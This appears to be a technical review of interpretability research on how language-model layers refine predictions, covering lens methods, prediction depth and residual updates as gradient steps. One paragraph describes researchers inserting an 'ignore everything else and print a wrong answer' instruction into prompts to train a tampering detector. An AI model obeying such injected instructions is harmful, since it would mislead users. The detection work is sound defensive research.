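In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked the top-ranked token through the layers of four open models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut passages of English Wikipedia off at random points, had the models predict the next token, and decoded every layer with a tuned lens. They also ranked each model's vocabulary by frequency. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23% to 25% of the text, and those outside the top thousand make up 35% to 40%.

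After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time. In the model's final predictions, this fell to about 33%. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent ranked first about 10% of the time after the first layer, and roughly four times as often in the final predictions.

Most of the early guesses changed by the final layer. When the first layer of Pythia-6.9B predicted one of the ten most frequent tokens, the final prediction was different almost 80% of the time. When it predicted a rare token, the final prediction was nearly always different. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In the lowest layers, attention has gathered little context, so the best guess is a common word, and later layers replace it as attention gathers more.

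A lens that always outputs "the" would match the final prediction perhaps 6% of the time, since "the" makes up 4% to 5% of the text and the model predicts frequent tokens somewhat more often than they occur. The frequent tokens read from layer 1 matched the final prediction about 20% of the time, so these readings depend to some extent on the input, presumably through the current token.

### Whether the early guesses come from the model or the lens

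The tuned lens could produce much of this pattern by itself, because its constant $b_l$ can put frequent tokens at the top even where a layer contains nothing about the next token. With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the early readings instead. They attribute this to the logit lens failing in early layers, since a meaningless reading will usually land among the tens of thousands of rare tokens.

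Gupta and colleagues argue that the frequent tokens reflect the content of the stream. They note that the probability the tuned lens assigns to each token, averaged over many inputs, matches the average in the model's output, so the lens does not exaggerate frequent tokens. However, training pushes the lens towards this match whatever the layer contains. They also point out that the lenses for all layers have the same training objective, yet frequent tokens dominate only in the early ones. But we would expect the same pattern if the lens relied on its constant term when the layer contained little useful information.

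Their experiment is more convincing. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss, and "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers. A training bias towards this one word can hardly explain that, though a bias towards frequent words in general might. The other common words kept their full weight, and if the unembedding gives such words similar directions, a constant that raises "of" and "a" would also raise "the". Removing $b_l$, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would be a more direct test.

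The frequent tokens decoded from early layers are therefore the best prediction an affine map can extract from those layers. It is less clear that the residual stream already encodes a preference for "the" at layer 1, because later blocks may add the preference for common words.

### From the current token to the next one

In the lower layers the logit lens often returns the current token, as it did for BLOOM and OPT. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, ran Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles. At each layer they counted how often the current token was among the lens's top five, and how often the next token in the text was. The early layers matched the current token, the middle layers matched neither, and the last layers matched the next one. In an article on the Fourier transform, the stream at the word "musical" decoded to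 "musical" up to layer 20 and to "instrument" from layer 21. (The article continued with "chord", so the final reading was plausible but wrong.)

To avoid depending on a top-five cutoff, they also placed each stream vector on an axis from 0, at the current token's embedding, to 1, at the next token's embedding. In Gemma-2-2B, the transition came at around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar transitions at other depths. Within a single sequence, some tokens switched earlier than others.

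Gemma uses the same table to embed and decode tokens, so the logit lens should return the current token before any block has run. How many layers this lasts is more informative, since the stream may already contain evidence about the next token while the original embedding still dominates the reading. Two lenses can therefore disagree about the same layer, because the logit lens returns the token that is still there, while the tuned lens can turn it into a prediction of what usually follows.

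Lys and colleagues regard the leftover input as interference and tried to reduce it. They trained 12-layer models with 150 million parameters using the rule

$$h_{l+1} = \alpha h_l + F_l(\mathrm{LN}(h_l)),$$

where a value of $\alpha$ below 1 weakens the skip connection. Removing it completely, with $\alpha = 0$, made training worse. Weakening it at the first layer alone lowered the validation loss. When the model could learn where to weaken it, training settled on the last layer, and benchmark scores rose slightly, for example from 34.74 to 35.50 on a collection of web text. The leftover input seems to cost these small models something, but not much.

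### The loss along the trajectory

The correct token can gain probability without any change in the top-ranked token. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) tested the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on 330 English idioms with the last word removed. They decoded every layer with the logit lens and computed the cross-entropy loss on the missing word. The median loss fell at almost every layer, even for the idioms the model got wrong, so the correct word usually gained probability when the model predicted a different one.

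The target is the true word rather than the model's own answer, so the result supports both the weak and the middle readings of iterative inference. However, the result comes from one narrow task and from the model family on which the logit lens first worked.

Brothers and colleagues also suggest that how quickly the stream converges reflects the model's uncertainty. To support this, they computed the loss on the token the model chose. At the last layer, it averaged 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for incorrect ones (probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15). A randomly chosen wrong completion had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one 92% of the time. But this figure uses only the last layer, where the loss reflects the model's confidence in its top choice. It shows that low-confidence answers are often wrong, but leaves open whether the earlier layers add any information. Brothers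 and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses confident errors and cannot distinguish a model's ignorance from a prompt with many good continuations.

The loss can also fall with depth in models without standard attention. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models, which carry information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, but they do have pre-norm residual blocks. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models, with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. In all four, perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers.

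The early layers of Mamba decoded to the current token, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to its use of the same table for embedding and unembedding. In a small Mamba model, even the tuned lens returned the current token in these layers, so early layers don't always decode to frequent words. RWKV has separate tables, and its logit lens perplexity in the early layers was much lower. The comparison rules out attention as the cause of the steady improvement, but it can't show that skip connections cause it, because all the models compared have them.

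### When the top guess settles

The *prediction depth* of an input is the number of layers after which the top-ranked answer stops changing. If the top-ranked answers after layers 1 to 6 are "the", "a", "Paris", "London", "Paris" and "Paris", the prediction depth is 5, even though "Paris" first appeared at layer 3.

Belrose and colleagues compared prediction depth with the point in training at which the model's answer to an example stopped changing, using 143 training checkpoints of Pythia 12B and multiple-choice tasks. On all 11 tasks they report, examples learned later also tended to settle in later layers, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. The logit lens gave a lower correlation on eight of the tasks and a negative one on two. Baldock and colleagues had earlier found the same relation in image classifiers.

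A model can settle on a wrong answer. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning with four options per question, Pythia 12B scored 21.4%, below chance, but the correlation was still 0.50.

Gupta and colleagues relate depth to difficulty in three further studies. In the first, they sorted predictions by part of speech in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank at around layer 5. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first did so at about layer 20. The researchers infer that easy tokens need fewer layers. But if a lens reads "the" from most early layers whatever the input, "the" will seem to have been predicted early whenever it is the final prediction. The researchers found a similar pattern when they recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks instead of the first, but if the reading stays on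 "the" throughout, that last entry is also early.

This problem affects the results on factual questions less, because names are rarely among the most frequent tokens. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12, because each token makes the next easier to predict.

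Single-token answers appeared at around layer 15, well before the first token of a longer answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to predict the rest of a longer answer before it can produce the first token. Alternatively, names that fit in one token may be more common and so easier to recall. The difference disappeared when the model gave a wrong answer.

For multiple-choice tasks, the readings fell into two phases. The permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and then their order changed in the second half. On MMLU, a broad exam, the top choice in Pythia-6.9B kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers.

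Gupta and colleagues checked the two phases without a lens. While a model answered an MMLU question, they replaced its stream vector at the answer position with the vector from the same layer of a run on a sentiment question. The model still answered with a letter when they made the replacement in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they made it in a later one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top. Llama 3 8B was the exception, partly because its readings included "neutral", which was not an option. The experiment confirms the depth by which the stream determines the type of answer, but doesn't show how the remaining layers choose between the options.

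### Answers that get worse with depth

A series of latent predictions can approach the model's output while moving away from the truth. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models classification tasks preceded by worked examples with false labels. The labels were false in a consistent way, so a prompt might label every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive". Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models on 14 datasets and decoded the layers with the logit lens.

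In the lower layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were true or false. Then the two curves separated. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. From there on, accuracy rose after true examples and fell after false ones. Switching off parts of the model above layer 16 shows which component is responsible:

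| GPT-J | Accuracy after false labels | Accuracy after true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without the late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Without attention in the late layers | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without feed-forward parts in the late layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Nearly all of the decline comes from attention in the late layers. Halawi and colleagues identified heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing just five heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9%. The effect varies between models. In GPT-NeoX-20B, switching off the late layers raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1%, a difference within statistical error.

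Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to repeat the experiment on three models for which the logit lens works poorly (BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo). On a task about the relation between two sentences, accuracy after false examples peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance.

None of this contradicts the weak reading, which concerns only the model's own output. Whether it contradicts the middle reading depends on the loss. Language models learn to continue text, and a text with forty consistently swapped labels will probably continue with another swapped label. The late heads may therefore improve next-token prediction while reducing accuracy on the task. This fits the errors GPT-J made, which were not random: it chose the swapped label more often as the number of false examples grew. But late layers also reduced accuracy when the labels were random and there was no rule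 to copy, so imitating a rule can't be the whole explanation.

Belrose and colleagues also used trajectories to detect tampering. They altered some of Pythia 12B's prompts by adding an instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. A detector trained only on normal trajectories identified the altered prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler method, which used only the stream vector at the middle layer, did at least as well on eight of the nine.

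### What the second half of the layers does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deeper models use their extra layers to build on earlier results or only spread the same computation over more layers. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. They usually tested it on ten grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset.

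Several measurements changed about halfway through the network. The relative update size dropped sharply and recovered only in the last few layers. For most of the first half, the updates pointed partly against the residual stream, which suggests that they were erasing content, but after the midpoint they pointed partly along it and so strengthened what was already there. The logit lens distribution also began to approach the final distribution, and the two shared more of their top five tokens.

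Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Let $\bar h_l$ be the stream in the altered run. They measured the effect on each later layer as

$$\frac{\|F_l(h_l) - F_l(\bar h_l)\|}{\|F_l(h_l)\|},$$

the change in its update relative to the update's normal length. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the layers of the second half were about as important for the output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers adjust the current prediction largely independently of one another.

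Another version of the experiment skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later ones. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. This is partly because a layer's output at one position can reach later positions only through attention in the layers above it. High layers have few such layers above them, and the last has none. But this does not explain why the effect drops sharply at the midpoint.

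If the model solved hard problems by chaining intermediate results, they should make more use of the later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later positions. The score did not rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of reasoning steps in factual questions.

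Csordás and colleagues also compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For each pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, and they infer that the larger model performs the same computation in smaller steps. This is weaker evidence than the skipping experiments, because any two models that progress from the current token towards a prediction might match in this way, and anything new in the larger model could be in the part of its stream that the map fails to predict.

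*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* concludes that the second half of the network mostly refines the probability distribution for the current token. The paper argues that this is wasteful, since most applications depend only on the few most probable tokens. The conference version extends the analysis to the OLMo 2 models.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all but one of their measurements, updates began to reinforce the stream between 56% and 75% of the way up, regardless of model size. This point came no later in models trained to reason at length before answering, and it didn't shift consistently as tasks got harder, from everyday language to competition math.

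Using the logit lens on the 32B model, which has 64 layers, Hu and colleagues found that the divergence from the final output did not fall below half its maximum until somewhere between layers 57 and 60. A drop this late counts against the weak reading unless the lens is at fault. The steady improvement under tuned lenses in other models suggests that it is, but a tuned lens for this model would be a better test. The measure is also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one 1.5B reasoning model, this drop came at layer 1 on grade-school math and at layer 24 on competition math.

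These findings don't necessarily contradict the results on prediction depth, where hard examples settled later. Prediction depth records when the top answer for one example stops changing, while the depth score measures which layers affect later positions. Hu and colleagues also averaged over whole datasets, and even a hard math problem contains many routine tokens. A model may settle some tokens early without doing any deeper computation on the others.

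The second half of a model's layers does not have to contribute so little. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2026) reports that models use their depth more effectively when developers add layers in the middle during training. Csordás and colleagues also found that small models trained from scratch on math problems used more layers for later steps of a calculation.

### The objection that any deep network would look like this

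In the LessWrong forum discussion under *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine, who runs AI Safety Tokyo, argues that the tuned lens does not show iterative prediction, because each layer of any trained network computes more useful features than the layers before it. If an image classifier progresses from lines to faces, a separate probe for each layer would classify images better from faces than from lines, even though no layer held a draft of the answer. Blaine suggests that a single lens that works at every layer would be better evidence. Lenses do transfer between the layers of Pythia 12B with a modest loss, but Blaine finds this suggestive but not compelling.

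The objection applies to the falling perplexity of tuned lenses. The first lens receives little more than the current token, and the last receives a stream that the unembedding can decode almost directly, so perplexity is bound to fall somewhat between the two. The objection also applies to the recurrent models, since they are deep networks too.

The logit lens uses the same decoder at every layer. In GPT-2 XL, the median loss under this decoder fell through nearly all of the 48 layers. A hierarchy of features, such as one from lines to faces, gives no reason to expect this, because a decoder for faces should produce nonsense when applied to lines. In newer models, the same test succeeds only in roughly the last third of Gemma-2-2B and the last tenth of Qwen 2.5 32B. The evidence that a model keeps a running guess in a fixed format therefore covers most of GPT-2 XL but only the upper layers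 of these newer models.

To measure how much of this is due to skip connections, one could train pairs of language models with the same depth, width and data, one with skip connections and one without, and compare them at equal loss. With a separate lens for each layer, predictions should improve with depth in both models. But if predictions from a single lens shared by all layers improved steadily only in the model with skip connections, then skip connections would matter more than the objection claims.

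In such a test, the shared lens would have to get better from layer to layer, not just keep working. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that a residual network carries most of its information along unchanged, which is enough to keep an old probe working. The plain model's layers may also store the same information in different coordinates, which would make the comparison unfair. Rotating each layer's coordinates to match those of the layer below, without using any predictions, would correct for this.

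The main practical difficulty is that deep networks without skip connections train badly, as Lys and colleagues found again at $\alpha = 0$. Models with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 would be easier to train, and comparing them would show whether the shared lens fails gradually as the skip connection weakens.

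## Why a block's update tends to lower the loss

In GPT-2 XL, the loss of the logit lens's predictions fell through nearly all of the 48 layers. Jastrzębski and colleagues had given a reason to expect this years earlier. They argued that in a network with skip connections, training pushes each block's update to point against the gradient of the loss. Their networks classified images, but Belrose and colleagues point out that the argument applies equally to transformers.

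### Expanding the loss one block at a time

Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss on the correct next token when the logit lens decodes the vector $h$. For the last vector, this is the model's actual loss. For an earlier vector, we call it the *readout loss*. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(h)$ points in the direction in which this loss rises fastest.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss after a small step by the loss before it plus the inner product of the step and the gradient. For the last block this gives

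$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}) + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}) + O\big(\|F_{L-1}\|^2\big).$$

The first term on the right can be expanded in the same way around $h_{L-2}$, and so on down to any block $l$:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_j) + \text{terms of order } \|F_j\|^2.$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, and one way to do so is to make the inner products negative. Each update then points more than 90 degrees away from the gradient, and therefore downhill. Jastrzębski and colleagues compare this with gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by adding small models one after another, each fitted to the negative gradient of the loss so far.

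The three-token example shows the calculation. The stream is (1, 0), the tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the last block adds (−0.1, 0.2). Suppose B is correct. With a softmax, the gradient is the average of the tokens' unembedding directions, weighted by their probabilities, minus the direction of the correct token:

$$0.665\,(1,0) + 0.245\,(0,1) + 0.090\,(-1,0) - (0,1) = (0.575,\,-0.755).$$

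Its inner product with the update is −0.209. The actual loss falls from 1.408 to 1.208, a change of −0.200, so the approximation is good. It gets worse as the updates get longer:

| Update | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.209 | −0.200 |
| (−1, 2) | −2.09 | −1.17 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| (−5, 0) | −2.88 | +2.61 |

In the second row, the predicted loss is below zero, which is impossible. In the last row, the update points downhill but overshoots, and C ends up with a probability of 0.98. The argument therefore holds only when updates are short relative to the stream. Most updates in trained networks are, partly because of weight decay and normalization.

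### The block does not know the correct token

If A is the correct token, the same update (−0.1, 0.2) has a positive inner product with the gradient, and the loss rises by 0.10. The gradient depends on which token comes next, so no block can compute it while the model is making its prediction. Training can only favor updates that have a negative inner product with the gradient on average.

Let $u_v$ be the unembedding direction of token $v$, $p(v)$ its probability in the latent prediction, and $q(v)$ how often it really follows this context. Without normalization, the gradient averaged over the possible next tokens is

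$$\sum_v \big(p(v) - q(v)\big)\,u_v,$$

which is zero when the latent prediction is already right. A block can therefore make progress on average only if it has found evidence that the current prediction misses. In the toy case, leaving C aside, the update (−0.1, 0.2) lowers the average loss if B is correct more than about a third of the time. The reading before the update put B's share at 27%.

### Angles in image networks

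Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each block's output and the gradient of the loss in four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. A cosine of −1 would mean that the update points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and 0 that it is perpendicular to the gradient. The average cosine was negative for every block, on both training and validation images, and they reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-100.

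In the two deeper networks, the cosines were more negative in the higher blocks, but even in the last block of a 110-layer network the cosine was only about −0.1. The lower blocks also made larger changes. In two of the four networks, the first block's update was up to twice as long as the vector it was added to, so the first-order expansion is of little use there. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the lower blocks mainly build new representations, while the higher ones refine the result.

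They then looked at which images the last five blocks of the 110-layer network improved. Many of the gains came from borderline cases, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer to or from the correct class. The loss rose on images that were already classified correctly.

The average loss fell after each of these blocks on the training images, but rose after the last one on the test images. This can happen even when the average cosine is negative, because the cosine ignores the lengths of the update and the gradient. A few images on which the network is confidently wrong can therefore raise the average loss considerably while hardly changing the average cosine.

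### Angles in Pythia 6.9B

Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens of text. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, and its absolute value never exceeded 0.05.

To find out what chance would produce, Belrose and colleagues drew 250 random vectors and computed the cosine for each pair. Only 5% of these cosines were below −0.0006, whereas nearly all of the measured ones were. The threshold is so close to zero because they joined the stream vectors of all 2,048 positions in a text into a single vector with 8,388,608 entries, and random vectors of that size are almost exactly perpendicular.

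The 95% therefore refers to whole texts, not single tokens. Suppose the cosines at individual positions averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about 58% of positions would have a negative cosine, yet the average over 2,048 independent positions would almost always be negative. Random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have cosines of about 0.016 in magnitude, so even a cosine of −0.05 at one position would be only about three times the typical chance value.

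Random vectors may also be too weak a baseline. Real updates and gradients are spread unevenly over directions, and a few of the stream's coordinates have very high variance, so two unrelated vectors from the same model could have larger cosines than random ones. Pairing updates from one text with gradients from another would give a better baseline. Still, chance alone should not make the cosines negative in all 32 layers, so their consistent sign is stronger evidence than their size.

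### What the rest of the update does

The squared cosine between an update and the gradient is the share of the update's squared length that lies along the gradient. For a cosine of 0.05, this share is 0.25%. The other 99.75% is perpendicular to the gradient and has no first-order effect on the loss.

Even an ideal update would look fairly inefficient by this measure. Suppose ten tokens are equally likely to come next, their unembedding directions are perpendicular and equally long, and the latent prediction is still spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. The best update then points equally towards all ten, and its cosine with the downhill direction for the token that actually comes next is about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. This uncertainty can explain part of the gap, but a cosine of 0.05 would require about 400 equally likely tokens.

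The final normalization divides out the length of the stream, so making the vector longer or shorter doesn't change the latent prediction, and the gradient of the readout loss is perpendicular to the stream. Csordás and colleagues found that updates in Llama 3.1 70B point partly against the stream in the first half of the network and partly along it in the second. The components along or against the stream have no first-order effect on the readout loss at that layer, though they may affect later blocks.

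Much of the rest of the update may be information for later blocks, as the shared-memory description of the stream suggests. For example, an attention head in a higher layer may need information about whether a quotation is still open. The measured cosines are compatible with most of each update being such information, and they don't support the view that a block mainly refines the next-token guess.

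An update can lower the loss noticeably even when its cosine with the gradient is small. The first-order change in the loss is the cosine times the lengths of the update and the gradient, so an update of length 10 with a cosine of −0.05 to a gradient of length 1 would lower the loss by about 0.5.

### The changes must add up

Some descent is guaranteed in any trained model, because the changes in readout loss from layer to layer must add up to the total change:

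$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) - \mathcal{L}(h_0) = \sum_{j=0}^{L-1}\big[\mathcal{L}(h_{j+1}) - \mathcal{L}(h_j)\big].$$

The average drop in loss per layer equals the total drop divided by the number of layers, whether or not the updates are small or the model has skip connections. Suppose the prediction read out before the first layer spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8, and the 32-layer model ends with a loss of 2.0. The average layer then lowers the loss by 0.275, even if the first 31 layers leave it unchanged and the last one produces the whole drop.

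The Taylor expansion is the same sum with each change replaced by its first-order approximation. Training lowers the total, but many different sets of terms can give the same total. So the finding that updates lower the loss on average shows little more than that the model works. How the decrease is spread across blocks is more informative, because the identity doesn't require the near-monotonic fall that Brothers and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL or the negative cosines in every layer of Pythia 6.9B.

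### Training lowers the final loss, not the readout loss

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a poor latent prediction in the middle of the network. The comparison with gradient boosting fails here because boosting fits each new model to improve the current prediction, while a residual network trains all its blocks together to improve the final prediction. A block may therefore make the latent prediction worse if later blocks can use what it wrote.

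In the same toy unembedding, suppose A is correct and the stream starts at (0, 0), so each token has a probability of one third. The first block writes its evidence for A along the second coordinate, adding (0, 1). The second block computes $F(x, y) = (3y, -y)$, which moves that evidence to the first coordinate and triples it. The stream goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (3, 0), and the readout loss rises from 1.10 to 1.55, then falls to 0.05.

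The first block's update has an inner product of +0.33 with the gradient of the readout loss, so to first order it raises that loss. But the second block depends on this update, and without it the loss would stay at 1.10. The gradient of the final loss, traced back through the second block, has an inner product of −3 with the same update, so to first order the update steeply lowers the final loss. The middle reading of iterative inference concerns the gradient of the readout loss.

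Balef and colleagues count *self-repair*, in which later layers correct or reduce the errors of earlier ones, as further support for iterative inference. But if later layers can repair errors, training puts less pressure on earlier layers to avoid them, so self-repair makes it less certain that every block improves the readout.

The claim that a block's update tends to lower the final loss has a firmer basis. If a block's output is multiplied by a factor $c$, then $c = 1$ is the normal network and $c = 0$ deletes the block. Training could change $c$ by rescaling the block's last weight matrix, so once training has converged, a small change in $c$ no longer lowers the average loss. If $c = 1$ is also the best value overall, deleting the block doesn't lower the loss either. But this shows only that the block is useful to the rest of the network. Convergence also implies that the gradient of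 the final loss, measured just after the update, should on average be perpendicular to the update. An experiment's results can therefore depend on whether it measures the gradient before or after the block.

Wu and Varshney (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Perspective on Transformers for Causal Language Modeling*, arrive at downhill updates without a Taylor expansion. Plain gradient descent builds up a weight matrix as a sum of its past changes. If $x_t$ was the matrix's input at training step $t$, $g_t$ the gradient with respect to its output, and $\eta_t$ the step size, then, neglecting the initial weights, a new input $x$ produces

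$$Wx \approx -\sum_t \eta_t\,(x_t\cdot x)\,g_t.$$

The last matrix of a feed-forward part outputs the update itself. The update is therefore a sum of negative gradients from training, with the most weight on examples similar to the current input. If similar inputs need similar corrections, the update will point roughly in a direction that lowers the loss.

These gradients, too, come from the final loss through the later layers. Many of them were also computed early in training, when those layers were different, so their sum may not match the current gradient. Wu and Varshney tested the idea on a six-layer model trained on artificial sequences generated from ten patterns. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay to match the derivation. The readout loss did fall from layer to layer.

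### Which gradient the experiments measured

Jastrzębski and colleagues made their main measurement on all blocks of all four networks. In three of these networks, the vectors in the early stages are the wrong size for the final classifier, so the gradient there can only have come from the final loss, through the later blocks.

In a second measurement, they attached the classifier directly after each block of the last stage, which does give the gradient of the readout loss. The cosine was again consistently negative. This measurement covers only 18 of the 54 blocks in the 110-layer network, but all 10 in the network with a single stage. The result is the most direct evidence for the middle reading in image networks.

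The evidence from Pythia 6.9B is less clear because Belrose and colleagues don't specify whether the gradient they measured passed through the later layers. They define $\mathcal{L}$ as the final classifier followed by the loss, which implies the readout gradient. If the gradient did pass through the later layers, the negative cosines show that layers help to lower the final loss, but provide little evidence about latent predictions.

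Brothers and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the readout loss directly, so their results, though limited to idioms, are the clearest support for the middle reading in a language model. It would be useful to compute both gradients at each position in the same model, along with the actual change in readout loss.

### Masked diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models start from a text in which many or all tokens are hidden and fill them in over several passes, each of which can use the words on both sides of a gap. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the layers of one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, on ten grade-school math problems with 64 passes each.

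The stream vectors before and after a layer had an average cosine of 0.93, so most layers changed the stream's direction only moderately, though the first layer was an exception. When Zhong and colleagues decoded each layer with the logit lens, the early layers predicted almost nothing. Cross-entropy was lower in the late layers, and accuracy rose with depth both for tokens that were still hidden and for those already filled in.

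The target in these measurements was the text the model eventually produced, whether or not it was correct. The results therefore support the weak reading, but they are relevant to the middle reading only to the extent that the model's answers were correct.

Zhong and colleagues also report that each layer's update points partly towards the final stream vector, which they take as evidence of movement towards the answer and not just drift. This is a different quantity from the angle to a loss gradient, and it is positive almost by construction. The path from layer $l$ to the end is the sum of the remaining updates, so it contains the update it is compared with:

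$$F_l\cdot(h_L - h_l) = \|F_l\|^2 + F_l\cdot\sum_{j>l}F_j(h_j).$$

If the updates were independent random steps of equal length, the cosine would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ layers left, or 0.25 with 16 layers left. For the last layer, it is exactly 1 in any model. Only a cosine above $1/\sqrt{n}$ would show that the layers move the residual stream toward a common endpoint.

A further experiment replaced blocks with the identity, so that the stream passed through them unchanged. Removing a single block lowered the share of correct answers from 70% to an average of 60.9%. Removing two consecutive blocks lowered it to 48.8%, and removing four lowered it to 28.8%. The test had only ten problems, so each answer counts for ten percentage points and only the overall trend is reliable. That trend suggests that many blocks contribute to the final answer, as training should ensure, but it doesn't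 show that each of them improves the intermediate reading.

### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

A block cannot compute the gradient of the next-token loss, because the next token isn't in its input. But a prompt with worked examples contains both questions and answers, so a model could compute a loss on those examples and reduce it layer by layer. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that small transformers do this on simple regression problems.

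Their typical prompt contains ten pairs of an input vector $x_i$ and a target number $y_i$, followed by a query input whose target the model has to predict. In each prompt, a new random linear rule connects inputs and targets. A conventional program would look for the rule's weights $W$ by gradient descent on the squared error,

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top},$$

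where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\eta$ the step size.

A transformer's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, but a layer can change the targets, which are in the residual stream, by adding an update. Subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from the target $y_i$ has the same effect on the error for that example as a step that adds $\Delta W$ to the weights $W$, because $(W + \Delta W)x_i - y_i = Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$.

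Attention is suited to computing that update. Starting from $W = 0$, the prediction for a query $x_q$ after one step is

$$\Delta W x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

This is a sum of values weighted by dot products between keys and a query, which is what attention computes without the softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues give explicit weights that make one layer of this *linear attention* perform a full step of gradient descent.

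A one-dimensional example has the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3, and $\eta = 0.2$. In three steps, the weight goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the prediction for the query goes from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. A model that did this with one step per layer would be a clear case of iterative inference.

Trained single-layer models closely matched the construction. They had the same loss as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs larger than any in training, and their predictions changed with the query in almost the same way. After correcting for differences in scale, von Oswald and colleagues could average the trained and constructed weights without increasing the loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains this match by showing that, for linear regression data, the single linear attention layer with the lowest possible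 training loss performs exactly one step of gradient descent.

Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Their behavior matched a variant in which each step also shrinks the inputs along the directions where they vary most, so that a single step size suits all directions better. To match a five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune two numbers per layer. Models with softmax attention and layer normalization, as in ordinary transformers, matched gradient descent less closely. The researchers say their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression problems, and they expect the findings to explain only a limited part of how models learn from prompts.

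A LessWrong post, *Gradient descent in activation space*, gives reasons to doubt that the result carries over to language models. The regression models were trained only on prompts of this kind, and each prompt fully defines the problem. GPT-3 has already learned the capitals of countries before it is given a few questions about them, so the examples mainly show what kind of answer is wanted. The post also argues that the single-layer match is less surprising than it looks, because one step of gradient descent on a linear model is itself a linear operation, and that the tuned variant has free parameters that make a good fit easier.

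*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) examined the evidence that in-context learning resembles gradient descent in realistic language tasks and models. It found gaps in how earlier work evaluated this similarity, including problematic metrics.

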